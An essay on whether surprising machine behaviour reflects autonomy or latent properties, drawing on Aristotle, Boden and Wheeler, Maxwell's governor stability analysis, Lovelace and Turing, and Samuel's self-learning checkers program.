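# Autonomy or latent properties: whether AI that surprises its makers differs in kind from older technology

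## What it means for a machine's surprising behaviour to be its own

Artefacts, the things people make for a purpose, have always done things their makers did not foresee. The usual explanation is that the artefact had a latent property, a feature that its materials, structure, program or training had already given it but that nobody had noticed or examined. Another explanation has become common for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for systems that learn. On this account, some machines surprise people because they follow a self-directed strategy, meaning that they select a course of action and adjust it in pursuit of an end that is in some sense their own. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether this explanation is ever correct, and about whether it would mark a difference in kind from older technology, meaning one that cannot be explained by having more or less of some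 shared feature.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer whose client wants a robot to roam the offices of a research department at night and clear up scraps of paper and empty cans. The engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce the robot's rules of movement. The algorithm generates candidate controllers, tests them, and produces the next generation by varying the more successful ones. The finished robot clears 72 per cent of the litter it finds, along strange paths that the engineer cannot fully explain in terms of sensors, motors and control program. The story and its 72 per cent figure are invented, but researchers were already evolving real robots in this way in the early 1990s.

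Suppose two people watch the robot swing wide around a desk, come back from the far side and trap a can against the wall. Both see the same behaviour, but one concludes that the robot had a plan for catching the can. The other replies that the manoeuvre follows from the wiring, the program and the shape of the room, and that nobody had looked closely enough at what the algorithm had built.

### Surprise depends on the observer

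Ronald and Sipper's article gives a good reason not to count the surprise itself in favour of the plan. With Mathieu Capcarrère, they had devised a test with three conditions for calling an artificial system "emergent". First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions among its components in one language, L1, which for the robot means sensor readings and motor commands. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does in another language, L2, such as "it avoids walls" or "it chases cans". Third, the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

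That last condition depends on a person's understanding as well as on the robot. Ronald and Sipper note that people are easily surprised, so what matters is how quickly the surprise fades, or how hard the observer must work to get from L1 to L2. With years of experience, engineers may come to understand a process so well that it stops surprising them. The robot could therefore qualify as emergent at first and fail to qualify later because somebody had analysed it in between, even if its code had not changed. Their contrasting example is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. Its engineer expects no surprises, since geometry is enough to predict where the cart will go. A visitor who had not noticed the lines might well think the cart knew the building.

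Research on consumer products also supports this. *Investigating users' reactions to surprising products* confirmed that a person's prior expectations are crucial to whether a design surprises them.

A complete account of a machine does not always remove the surprise. Margaret Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), a paper on what AI can teach people about human self-control, describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that mutates and combines small pieces of code to breed new images. Sims can read the code behind any picture, and the code of its parents, but he often cannot say why that code produces that picture. Boden attributes this partly to the number of changes the program makes at once; if it made one at a time, he could work out what was happening by patient study. She compares the program with Craig Reynolds's "Boids", simulated birds that each follow three local rules: keep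 a minimum distance from other objects, match the speed of the neighbours, and move towards the neighbours' centre. Together they flock, and the flock flows around obstacles, although no rule mentions a flock. Anyone who reads the rules can see why this happens. Sims's pictures are much harder to explain, yet nobody is inclined to think that a picture has a plan.

Boden adds that a process can be fully deterministic and still unpredictable, because the equations have no general solution and the only way to learn the outcome is to run the process. A failed prediction may therefore result from the mathematics and be no evidence of autonomy. Predictable behaviour can also be autonomous. In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Michael Wheeler follows Daniel Dennett in holding that someone can steer a self-controlling agent by arranging circumstances to which it responds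 predictably, and that the agent need not lose its basic claim to autonomy. An agent may also decide by coin toss so that a rival cannot guess the decision, in which case the unpredictability comes from the coin.

### Aristotle's bed

If surprise can't tell us whether a behaviour is the machine's own, the behaviour's origin might. In *Physics*, book II, chapter 1, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature (animals, plants, and simple bodies such as earth and fire) from things that exist through other causes. A natural thing has within itself a source of motion and rest, whether it changes in place, size or quality. A bed or a coat, considered simply as a bed or a coat, has "no innate impulse to change".

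A bed also consists of wood, and wood has impulses of its own. If the bed catches fire, it burns as wood, just as the same planks would have burned if the carpenter had made a table. Aristotle takes a stranger example from Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, wood would come up, not another bed. Antiphon thought this proved that the wood is the bed's real nature. Aristotle prefers to use "nature" for form, since human beings beget human beings while beds do not beget beds, but he keeps the contrast between the bed and its wood. That contrast fits the latent property well, because the burning comes from inside the thing but does not depend on its being a bed.

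Aristotle also saw that some artefacts might change themselves, and he compares them to a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is in the man who recovers, but he cures as a doctor and recovers as a patient, and he merely happens to be both. Aristotle allows that some artefacts contain the source of a change in this incidental way, and not because of what they are. So a cause inside a machine is not enough to make the machine's behaviour its own. The machine must also change because of the kind of thing it is, and whether it does is less obvious for a machine whose whole purpose is to learn than for a bed. Fourie is among those who still use Aristotle's framework, and applies it to the goals of AI systems.

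An Aristotelian could reply that any cleverness in the robot is the engineer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* explains that Aristotle locates the moving cause of an artefact in the craftsman's art. The craftsman's soul contains the form of the product, and the tools pass it on without possessing it in the same way. The evolved robot is harder to fit into this view because the engineer had in mind the result, a clean floor, but not the controller that achieves it. Nobody had that controller in mind until the algorithm produced it. Aristotle had no occasion to consider whether the art of setting up such a search includes the art of making whatever the search finds.

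In chapter 5 of the same book, Aristotle shows how luck can look like a plan. A man who is collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to get his money there. The outcome looks intended because he would have gone for that purpose had he known, but it was luck. Aristotle says such results come about neither always nor for the most part, so the observer who saw a plan can move the desk, or drop the can somewhere else, and see whether the robot still catches it. Directed development is change in a system's behaviour that serves an end, rather than change that merely happens to the system. Luck can produce the same appearance once or twice, but hardly every night.

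### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" tends to obscure how far serving an end is from having one, because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in AI research a system is autonomous if it functions properly without direct human intervention. Philosophers, drawing on the Greek *nomos* (law), reserve the word for beings that prescribe the rules of their own action. An automaton also moves by itself, but it follows rules that someone else supplied. Spiegel thinks that learning algorithms blur the line between automatons and autonomous beings, since they depend less on their programmers than a coffee machine does.

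Operational autonomy is working without moment-to-moment human control, regardless of who set the goal. Full autonomy is the ability to form and revise one's own goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place roughly these two at opposite ends of a spectrum. A self-driving car that finds its own route has basic machine autonomy, which a remote-controlled car lacks. At the other end are mature human beings, who generate, rank and modify their goals and can reflect critically on the values behind them. Formosa and colleagues put the AI of their day near the basic end and compare it to a person whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes the system's values and the system cannot critically revise them. Upbringing imposes values on everyone, so the comparison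 depends on the claim that the system cannot revise its values, which is a claim about particular systems at a particular date.

Even a milder term such as "agency" needs some care. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Two of the three conditions in its own definition of "functional agency" are that the system can generate actions towards a given objective and that it can represent how actions relate to outcomes, and neither depends on who gave the objective.

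Systems with a lot of operational autonomy can shock people without planning anything. Wheeler recounts how a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. He also describes a network, studied by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, that had been trained to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. When the researchers altered a few pixels, too slightly for a human eye to notice, the network no longer classified the cars as cars. This weakness was a latent property that arose in training and that nobody had known to look for, and it can be explained without a philosophy of autonomy.

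### Boden's aspects of control and Wheeler's life-plan

Boden's paper tries to map the wide range of cases between a self-driving car and a person who plans a life. She begins with two conflicting intuitions. One is that a creature has little autonomy if its surroundings dictate its every move. The classic example is Herbert Simon's ant, whose erratic path Simon explained as a series of simple, immediate reactions to obstacles. The other intuition, common among builders of insect-like robots, is that a creature controlled by an internal plan is a puppet. Boden reconciles the two by treating autonomy as a matter of control and distinguishing three aspects of control.

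One aspect is how far the system's response depends on its own past experience, and not only on its present surroundings and original equipment. Two machines that leave the factory identical may later respond differently to the same event because they have learned from different events.

Another is self-generation, or how far the controlling mechanisms arose within the system instead of coming from a designer. Boden has in mind behaviour like flocking, which emerges from simple rules that do not specify it. She also mentions simulated robots whose networks adapted to a task over many generations. If a robot did not need its whiskers, its network could lose the links to them and use the spare units for its eyes. Wheeler cautions that self-organisation cannot be sufficient for autonomy, because chemical reactions and slime moulds organise themselves too.

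The remaining aspect is reflection, which is how far a system can examine its own mechanisms and selectively change them in the light of wider concerns. Evolutionary programs do modify themselves selectively, but Boden points out that they copy biological evolution, not deliberation. In 1993 she looked for deliberation in the older style of AI, which used explicit plans and levels of planning.

Wheeler accepts all this but finds it incomplete. He argues that for people to take seriously the fear of a superintelligence with its own goals, a machine would have to arrive at its own life-plan and then modify that plan in light of experience and evidence. Boden hints at this capacity, but her account does not guarantee it, because a system could learn, organise itself and alter its own mechanisms while still serving an end that somebody else had permanently fixed.

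Wheeler leaves open what makes a life-plan the agent's own, since an answer seems to require a theory of the self and perhaps of consciousness. He instead asks a more tractable question, whether a machine could take new beliefs, desires and values into the set that governs its behaviour. He cites neuroscientific work suggesting that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in, and notes that AI has long used such methods. This is the least secure step in the chapter, because an agent can learn what is likely from evidence, but it is much less clear that it can learn what to want from evidence alone.

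Both philosophers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, because a system can have more or less of every aspect they name. It can learn a little or a lot, and reflect on one of its rules or on most of them. Wheeler pictures Boden's aspects as three axes of an "autonomy space" in which each entity has a position. This picture also shows how mechanisms could together amount to autonomy without anything mysterious being added.

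If autonomy is a position in a space with several axes, a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, however far apart they are. This is a problem for anyone who claims that AI differs in kind from older machines. A defender of the claim can answer that the axes have a zero, since a bed, for example, does not learn at all. That is fair, but it puts the break at the first machine that learned from its own past, much earlier than most people who speak of a break have in mind. The defender can instead add an axis, as Wheeler does with the life-plan, and say that the new thing is the ability to revise ends. In that case, a machine's methods for reaching a given end, however ingenious, are not evidence of a difference in kind.

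Some researchers reject the graded picture. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest, which handle information in a qualitatively different way. This condition is necessary but not presented as sufficient, so a system that met it might still not be an agent. Others draw the line between living things and made ones. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish approaches that see at most a difference in the amount of autonomy between organisms and most artificial agents from those that see a qualitative difference. The two camps disagree over whether a system must constitute its own identity or may receive it from a designer. Formosa and colleagues lean towards the stricter view. Their example of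 basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting itself to stay alive, whereas a machine-learning system optimises an outcome that people specified.

### Five questions

An investigator cannot learn from any of these accounts what to look for in a given machine. The five questions below draw on all of these accounts, though no author named so far proposes the five as a set. The questions rely on the ordinary distinction between an end, which is what behaviour is for, and the means, which are the steps taken to reach it.

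1. Who set the end?
2. What found the means?
3. Does the behaviour adjust to reach the same end when circumstances change?
4. Can the system revise the end?
5. Could examination beforehand have predicted the result?

For the litter robot, the client set the goal, the engineer turned it into a standard of success, and an evolutionary search found the means. The robot copes with litter wherever it lies, but in Ronald and Sipper's account the engineer evolves it afresh on the spot for a new building or a different disposal policy. The robot cannot revise the goal. The engineer could not have predicted much by reading the controller, though trial runs did show how well the robot would perform.

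The observer who spoke of a plan was partly right, because a search had found a can-catching method that no person devised. But on this account the search ended before the robot started its rounds, and the robot had no influence on what the search was for.

Unlike the answers to the other four questions, the answer to whether the behaviour could have been predicted depends on the examiner as well as the machine. It depends on who is looking, what tools they have, and whether running a copy counts as examination. A machine whose behaviour is predictable may still have a strategy, since people can often foresee what a determined person will do. Unpredictability isn't enough to establish a strategy, because Sims's pictures were unpredictable and had none. But it does undermine the complaint that somebody should simply have looked harder.

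### Whether the two explanations compete

The observers in the office may not contradict each other. Dennett says we can explain the same system by its physical properties (the physical stance), by how it is designed to work (the design stance), or by beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). "Its wiring makes it turn there" and "it is after the can" might then both be true of the robot, at different levels. Boden similarly holds that a mechanical account of human autonomy shows how autonomy is possible and does not explain it away.

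Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard list of conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice by whoever is judging. The boundary of a person with a stick can be drawn to include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming at 20 degrees, and a rock on a slope as aiming to roll down. Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour raises a formal version of the same problem, because a goal that rewards nothing is consistent with everything the system does. A fixed rule that matches actions to situations is adaptive if any change of output counts, but rigid if one notices that the same situation always gets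 the same action. The question about changed circumstances therefore has no answer until somebody says which adjustments count.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. If the argument is sound, people may have to accept that consequence. The argument is weaker in its use of the word "arbitrary". Abel and colleagues show that several frames are available, but that doesn't mean nothing favours one over another, and they leave a formal definition and a proof for later work. They themselves mention one possible criterion, Dennett's idea that a description in terms of goals has to be useful. By that standard, giving the rock a "goal" adds nothing to what gravity already explains, while a night watchman who thinks of the robot as "after the cans" might be able to predict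 where it will go next.

If usefulness is the standard, the two observers disagree less than they think. Everything a machine does has some basis in its construction, history and surroundings, so the second observer can always find a property that nobody had examined. The first observer only needs to show that attributing goals to the machine helps people predict something they could not, in practice, predict from its wiring diagram. A strategy might even be a latent property, if training had put it there and nobody had looked.

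## The steam-engine governor: a self-regulating machine that misbehaved

In 1788 James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, already used in windmills, to control the speed of his steam engine. It usually worked, but on some engines the speed kept swinging up and down, and for decades nobody could explain why. The governor is a good test of the idea that a machine's surprises come from properties nobody has examined, because someone eventually examined these properties and described them mathematically.

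### How the governor holds a speed

An engine that drives a textile mill speeds up when somebody disconnects a loom and slows down when somebody connects one. Without a governor, an attendant has to keep adjusting the steam valve. Ball and Holmes, in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos*, describe how the governor takes over this work. A belt or gears from the flywheel turn a shaft, and two steel balls hang from the shaft on hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. When a heavier load drags the engine below its proper speed, the balls drop and the valve opens to let in more steam. This is feedback, because the error in speed moves the valve and nobody has to know how many looms are running.

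The governor therefore has operational autonomy, since it works without an attendant at the valve, but it does not hold the speed perfectly. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell classed Watt's device as a "moderator" because extra driving power still leaves the engine running a little faster. He reserved the name "governor" for machines in which the correction keeps building while the speed is wrong, which returns the engine to exactly its original speed. In the equations Ball and Holmes use for Watt's device, the steady speed varies inversely with the square root of the load, so a load 10 per cent heavier would slow the engine by about 5 per cent.

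### Hunting

Nineteenth-century engineers called the swings "hunting". They can arise because the balls have mass and so lag behind changes in the engine's speed. If the load drops and the engine runs fast, the balls rise and narrow the valve, which slows the engine. By the time the speed is right again, the balls may still be too high and the valve too nearly closed, so the engine keeps slowing. The balls then drop too far, the valve opens too wide, and the engine runs too fast again. Unless friction takes enough energy out of each swing for the engine to settle, the governor keeps the swings going or makes them bigger.

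Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, describe the problem as inexplicable at the time, because the same device kept one engine steady and made another oscillate badly enough to risk breaking it. According to *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021), about 75,000 steam engines in England alone had Watt governors in 1868, and accidents were frequent because engineers had no theory for setting the governor's parameters. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had tried to analyse governors with differential equations in 1840 but could not solve the resulting equation.

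### Maxwell's stability condition

Maxwell asked what happens when a machine running at a uniform speed is disturbed. The disturbance can grow steadily, die away steadily, oscillate in growing swings or oscillate in shrinking ones. With a good governor, every disturbance dies away, with or without oscillation.

To find out which would happen, he wrote equations of motion for the machine and its governor together, simplified them for small disturbances, and looked for solutions that vary with time t as e^(st). The possible values of s are the roots of a polynomial. A real root corresponds to a disturbance that grows or dies away steadily, and a pair of complex roots, which Maxwell called "impossible" roots, corresponds to an oscillation. The machine settles only if every real root, and the real part of every complex root, is negative.

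For a simple governor the polynomial is a cubic, s³ + as² + bs + c, where a, b and c are positive and depend on the masses, the friction and the linkages. It is possible to tell whether the motion settles without solving the cubic. Any such cubic factors into (s + p)(s² + qs + r), where p is positive. An oscillation can come only from the second factor, and it dies away only if q, which measures the damping, is positive. Multiplying out gives a = p + q, b = pq + r and c = pr, so ab − c = q(p² + b). Since p² + b is positive, q is positive exactly when ab is greater than c.

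With a = 2 and b = 3, ab is 6, and the behaviour depends on c:

| c | ab − c | Complex roots | Each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −0.17 ± 1.55i | about half as large |
| 6 | 0 | ±1.73i | the same size |
| 8 | −2 | 0.12 ± 1.88i | about one and a half times as large |

On a real machine the growing swings at c = 8 would stop growing when the parts reached the limits of their travel.

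Maxwell had met this behaviour in a governor designed by Fleeming Jenkin. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, it controlled a spinning coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. A spinning piece rubbed against the edge of a loose wheel, and as the wheel turned it tightened a brake. Maxwell's condition for this machine is

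(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B

M is the machine's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation), B is the moment of inertia of the loose wheel and the parts that move with it, F is how strongly an excess of speed turns the wheel, Y is the viscous drag on the wheel, and G is how much braking each unit of the wheel's movement produces. This condition is the rule that ab must exceed c, rearranged for Jenkin's governor. G appears only in c, the last coefficient of the cubic, so a stronger brake raises c without changing a or b, as in the table.

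Hunting could therefore come from too much correction. Jenkin's governor had adjustments that increased its regulating power. As that power increased, the regulation became faster and faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell's remedy was more drag, which an engineer could supply by attaching a weight to the wheel and hanging the weight in a thick liquid.

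Ivan Vyshnegradskii, a professor in St Petersburg, worked out a stability condition for Watt's own governor in the 1870s, which Maxwell had not done. *Hopf Bifurcations in a Watt Governor With a Spring* (2008) describes his style as easier for engineers to understand. In Ball and Holmes's version of his result, the engine settles to a steady speed only if the friction coefficient times the flywheel's moment of inertia times the running speed is greater than twice the mass of a ball times the load. Without friction the first product is zero, so the engine cannot settle. On this model, an attendant could have made a steady engine start hunting by oiling the joints too well.

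### The oscillation before the theory

Everything in that condition except the load is a feature of the engine as built and maintained, or follows from those features once the load is known. An engine that hunted under a certain load in 1868 would have hunted under the same load in 1800, if someone had built it then. Maxwell's paper added to what people knew about governors but left the machines as they were, which makes the oscillation a very clear example of a latent property. It came from parts the inventors had chosen themselves, yet they had missed it. Maxwell explained that the inventors of a governor "confine their attention to the way in which it is designed to act", which generally corresponds to the real root, and take no notice of the complex ones.

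The load complicates this a little because it depends on the mill, not the engine. In Ball and Holmes's equations, a heavier load also lowers the running speed, so it reduces stability in two ways. If the first product is 1.2 times the second, the engine settles. If the mill then connects enough looms to raise the load by a fifth, the ratio falls to about 0.91 and the engine hunts. The owner would see it go wrong although nobody had touched the governor. The design had fixed how the engine would respond to each load, including loads nobody had yet tried.

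Even a trial run could have missed the problem. Furtat and Kuznetsov study a version of Watt's governor with dry friction, which opposes sliding with a constant force. They describe it by a stiffness A and a damping coefficient B, scaled so that Vyshnegradskii's condition becomes AB > 1. With A = 1.4 and B = 1, the governor settles after any disturbance. With A = 0.75 and B = 1, it settles after a small one, but a larger one can start an oscillation that persists. Such oscillations are called "hidden" because an investigator can't find them by starting the system near an unstable equilibrium. An engineer who gave the second governor only a small nudge would have seen it settle and could have wrongly approved it. Mathematicians were still working out the exact boundaries of the governor's stability in 2025.

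### Surprises of mechanism and surprises of use

The philosopher Don Ihde called the belief that a designer can build a technology's uses into it the "designer fallacy". He modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' name for the idea that a text means whatever its author intended. He argues that the belief overlooks the limits and possibilities of the material, the uses that people discover for themselves, and the culture in which they discover them. The same object can settle into several different uses, a feature he calls multistability.

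One of his examples is the weak glue on Post-it notes. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, was trying to make a strong adhesive but produced one that held paper lightly and peeled off. It had no obvious use. Some years later his colleague Art Fry, whose paper bookmarks kept falling out of his hymn book, thought of putting the glue on them.

Hunting was behavior that the governor's makers had not expected, whereas the Post-it note was a new use for a glue that still behaved just as Silver had found. The two surprises call for different kinds of investigation. Someone using Maxwell's method can predict hunting from the engine and its load, but nobody could have predicted the glue's use in a hymn book from its chemistry, because that use depended on Fry and his bookmarks.

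Most artefacts can produce both kinds of surprise. The glue's weakness was also a surprise of mechanism, because the chemist had wanted a strong glue, and the governor was later used outside the mill. Ball and Holmes mention its use in the drives that keep telescopes pointed at the stars, and Furtat and Kuznetsov say that modified versions still protect wind turbines in hurricanes. A new use can also lead to a surprise of mechanism, as when a mill connects more looms than its engine has ever driven.

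Rosenberger reports in *AI & Society* that Ihde described the philosopher's position as an antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both seem justified. The first is that history shows technologies defy prediction. The second is that designers, and philosophers who work with them, still have to do their best to forecast where a technology will go. The first claim is convincing about how technologies are used but seems too strong about their mechanisms, since a condition on three coefficients was enough to predict when a governor would hunt.

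The designer fallacy is also of limited help in deciding whether machines direct themselves. When people find a new use for an artefact, they supply its new purpose, as they did when they used the glue for bookmarks. Only a surprise in how a machine works could be evidence that it has a purpose of its own.

### Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why people's deliberate actions often have consequences they did not anticipate. People may be ignorant of something relevant, or make an error. They may want the intended result so badly that they do not consider any others, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require an action regardless of its consequences. And a public prediction may change the behaviour it was about.

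Merton was writing about social action, so his list applies to artefacts only through the people who make and use them. Ignorance fits hunting best. Merton noted that people often have to act before they know enough, and mill owners could hardly have waited until 1868 to regulate their engines. The error Merton had in mind was the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, and an engineer who copied a successful governor onto an engine with a lighter flywheel would have made that mistake. The immediacy of interest describes anyone who kept turning up a governor's regulating power because the speed recovered faster each time.

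Basic values may explain why people adopt a machine, but they do little to explain what it then does. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on its orbit, whereas Marx's predictions about the growing misery of workers influenced the events they described. A governor is like the comet, because Maxwell's paper could affect one only by persuading an engineer to rebuild it. That is less obviously true of a machine that learns from what people write about machines.

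*Unintended by Design* traces the phrase "unintended consequences" back to Merton and criticises how people now use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. The history of the governor partly supports this criticism. A builder in 1800 could honestly say that nobody knew why engines hunted. By 1880 a builder could have checked the design against a published condition, although Maxwell's paper was hard to follow and few engineers used it. "Latent property" covers both cases, so calling hunting latent does not settle whether anyone was to blame.

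### Whether the governor has an end of its own

Ball and Holmes say that the study of feedback made people aware of systems that can "regulate their own destiny". A governor corrects an engine's speed because of how its parts fit together, whereas Aristotle's bed burns only because it is made of wood. Hunting comes from the same arrangement of parts, and the balls and valve would not hunt if they were lying on a bench. Both the correction and the hunting therefore have a source inside the machine and belong to it because it is a governor.

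Most people would probably still say that the governor has no goal of its own, and the best reason is that somebody else chose the speed. *Hopf Bifurcations in a Watt Governor With a Spring* describes a later design in which a spring balances the outward pull of the balls, and the spring's tension sets the engine's speed. Whoever adjusts the spring chooses the governor's goal, and the governor cannot adjust the spring itself. An engineer could add a second device to adjust it, but would then have to give that device a target.

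Hunting is a weaker reason to doubt that the governor really has steady speed as its end, since a person with a tremor may overshoot a cup several times and still want the cup. But that person can also steady the arm with the other hand, ask for a straw or decide not to drink. A hunting governor keeps opening and closing the valve through the same linkage that is causing the trouble. It adjusts to a range of loads, but only by the method its designer gave it, and if that method needs more friction, somebody has to add it.

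Dennett's work suggests that talk of goals is justified where it helps people to predict. A mill hand who thinks of the governor as trying to keep the engine steady will correctly expect steady running when c = 4, but will wrongly expect it when c = 8. Maxwell's cubic gives the right answer in both cases without any assumption about the governor's goals.

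## Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo: moves the authors could not have made

The engineers who built governors chose both the speed an engine should run at and the mechanism that held it there. Someone who writes a program that learns a game supplies the rules and the aim of winning, but leaves the program to work out much of how to play. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote such a program for checkers (draughts), and it came to play better than he did. Doubts about whether a machine like this contributes anything of its own go back more than a century before Samuel's program.

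### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, but never finished building it. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about it by Luigi Menabrea and added long notes of her own, *Notes by the Translator*, in which she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do, so it can follow an analysis but cannot anticipate a mathematical truth.

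She granted that the engine could influence science indirectly. Mathematicians would have to reorganize what they knew to put formulas into a form the engine could use, and in doing so they would see their subject in a new way. On this account, the new insight belongs to the people who prepare the formulas.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered two versions of Ada Lovelace's objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people could pass the same test, since nobody can be sure that their original work did not grow from something they were taught. The second was that a machine can never take people by surprise. He said this was false, because machines often surprised him. This happened when he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and wrongly assumed, for instance,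 that two voltages were equal.

That answers the restatement but not Lovelace's original point. Turing's surprise at a voltage is like a mill owner's surprise at a hunting engine, and nobody thinks the engine originated anything. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that a person needs the same creative act to be surprised by anything, whether a human being, a book or a machine. He was probably right, but a book can surprise its reader without originating any of its contents.

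Two other arguments in the paper are stronger. Turing noticed that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. This is false, so people can order a machine to do something without knowing what they have ordered. He also proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child, with rewards and punishments, and predicted that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Lovelace said that the engine does what we *know how* to order, but a teacher who could not describe the pupil's method did not know how to order it. Turing had taught an experimental "child machine" only a few things when he wrote this, so Samuel's program was a much better test.

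### How Samuel's program learned

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. He estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take far longer than the age of the universe, even on an extremely fast machine. So the program looked only a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the branch with the best score for itself and that its opponent would pick the one with the worst score for the program.

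The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as control of the centre or the number of available moves. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. A feature that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the bottom of the list, and the next in line replaced it. The program could not change one further feature, the advantage in pieces, which defined its goal. Samuel wrote that if he reversed the sign of this feature, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and would get better at it with practice.

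For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck in a way of playing that no small change would improve.

Alpha also needed a way to judge its weights during a game. Samuel relied on the fact that a crude score becomes more reliable when the program looks further ahead. After each pair of moves, Alpha compared its score for the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the new one. Samuel called the difference *delta*. A positive delta meant that Alpha had probably undervalued its earlier position, so the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight.

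The program set each feature's weight using a correlation, C, which recorded how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. Early in learning, each new result moved C one-sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the signs agreed, or towards −1 if they did not. The program gave the feature with the largest C a fixed maximum weight. If that C was between n and n + 1 times another feature's C, the other feature's weight was the maximum divided by 2ⁿ.

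Suppose the maximum weight is 16 and only two features matter. The program has scored its position at +4, but after the next pair of moves the look-ahead gives +10, so delta is +6. In the earlier position, mobility counted in the program's favour and control of the centre counted against it.

| Feature | C before | Weight before | Sign agrees with delta? | C after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
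| Centre | 0.48 | 16 | no | 0.48 − 1.48/16 = 0.3875 | 16 |
| Mobility | 0.20 | 4 | yes | 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25 | 8 |

Before the update, the ratio of the two correlations is 2.4, so n is 2 and mobility's weight is a quarter of the maximum. The update from one move lowers the ratio to 1.55, so n falls to 1 and the weight doubles to half the maximum.

If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign and began to count as a weakness what it had counted as a strength. This happened often in a second series of tests. After 13 or 14 games, many of the signs the program started with had turned out to be wrong.

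Early versions of the program were erratic, partly because they compared a score calculated with their old weights against one calculated with their new weights, which made the weights oscillate. Maxwell would have recognized the problem, which Samuel likened to the instability that long delays produce in an electrical feedback loop. Samuel fixed it by having the program recalculate the old score after each change to the weights.

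Samuel had to supply the goal in more than one place. In a separate experiment, the program learned by rote, storing positions and their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is winning, so every move scored equally well and nothing steered the program toward finishing the game. Samuel made the score shrink slightly with each additional move, so the program chose quick wins and slow defeats. He also saw that a program trained only to make its present score match its later score could succeed perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes. The fixed piece advantage prevented this.

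The program also could not invent new features. Samuel wanted it to but found no satisfactory method, so everything it learned was a weighting of features he had thought of or, in a few cases, stumbled on. In 1962 it won a well-publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program Chinook later played checkers at world-championship level. In his account, Nealey made a losing move, the program then blundered, and Nealey failed to take advantage. Nealey won the rematch by one game, with five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world title.

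The program came to play better than Samuel without becoming a great player, and that is enough to answer Lovelace. Samuel knew how to order it to learn, but he could not have ordered it to play as it did, because he did not know how to play that well.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. The checkers programs were his main evidence. They could beat their programmers, and people who had played them reported originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and may be dangerous for that reason.

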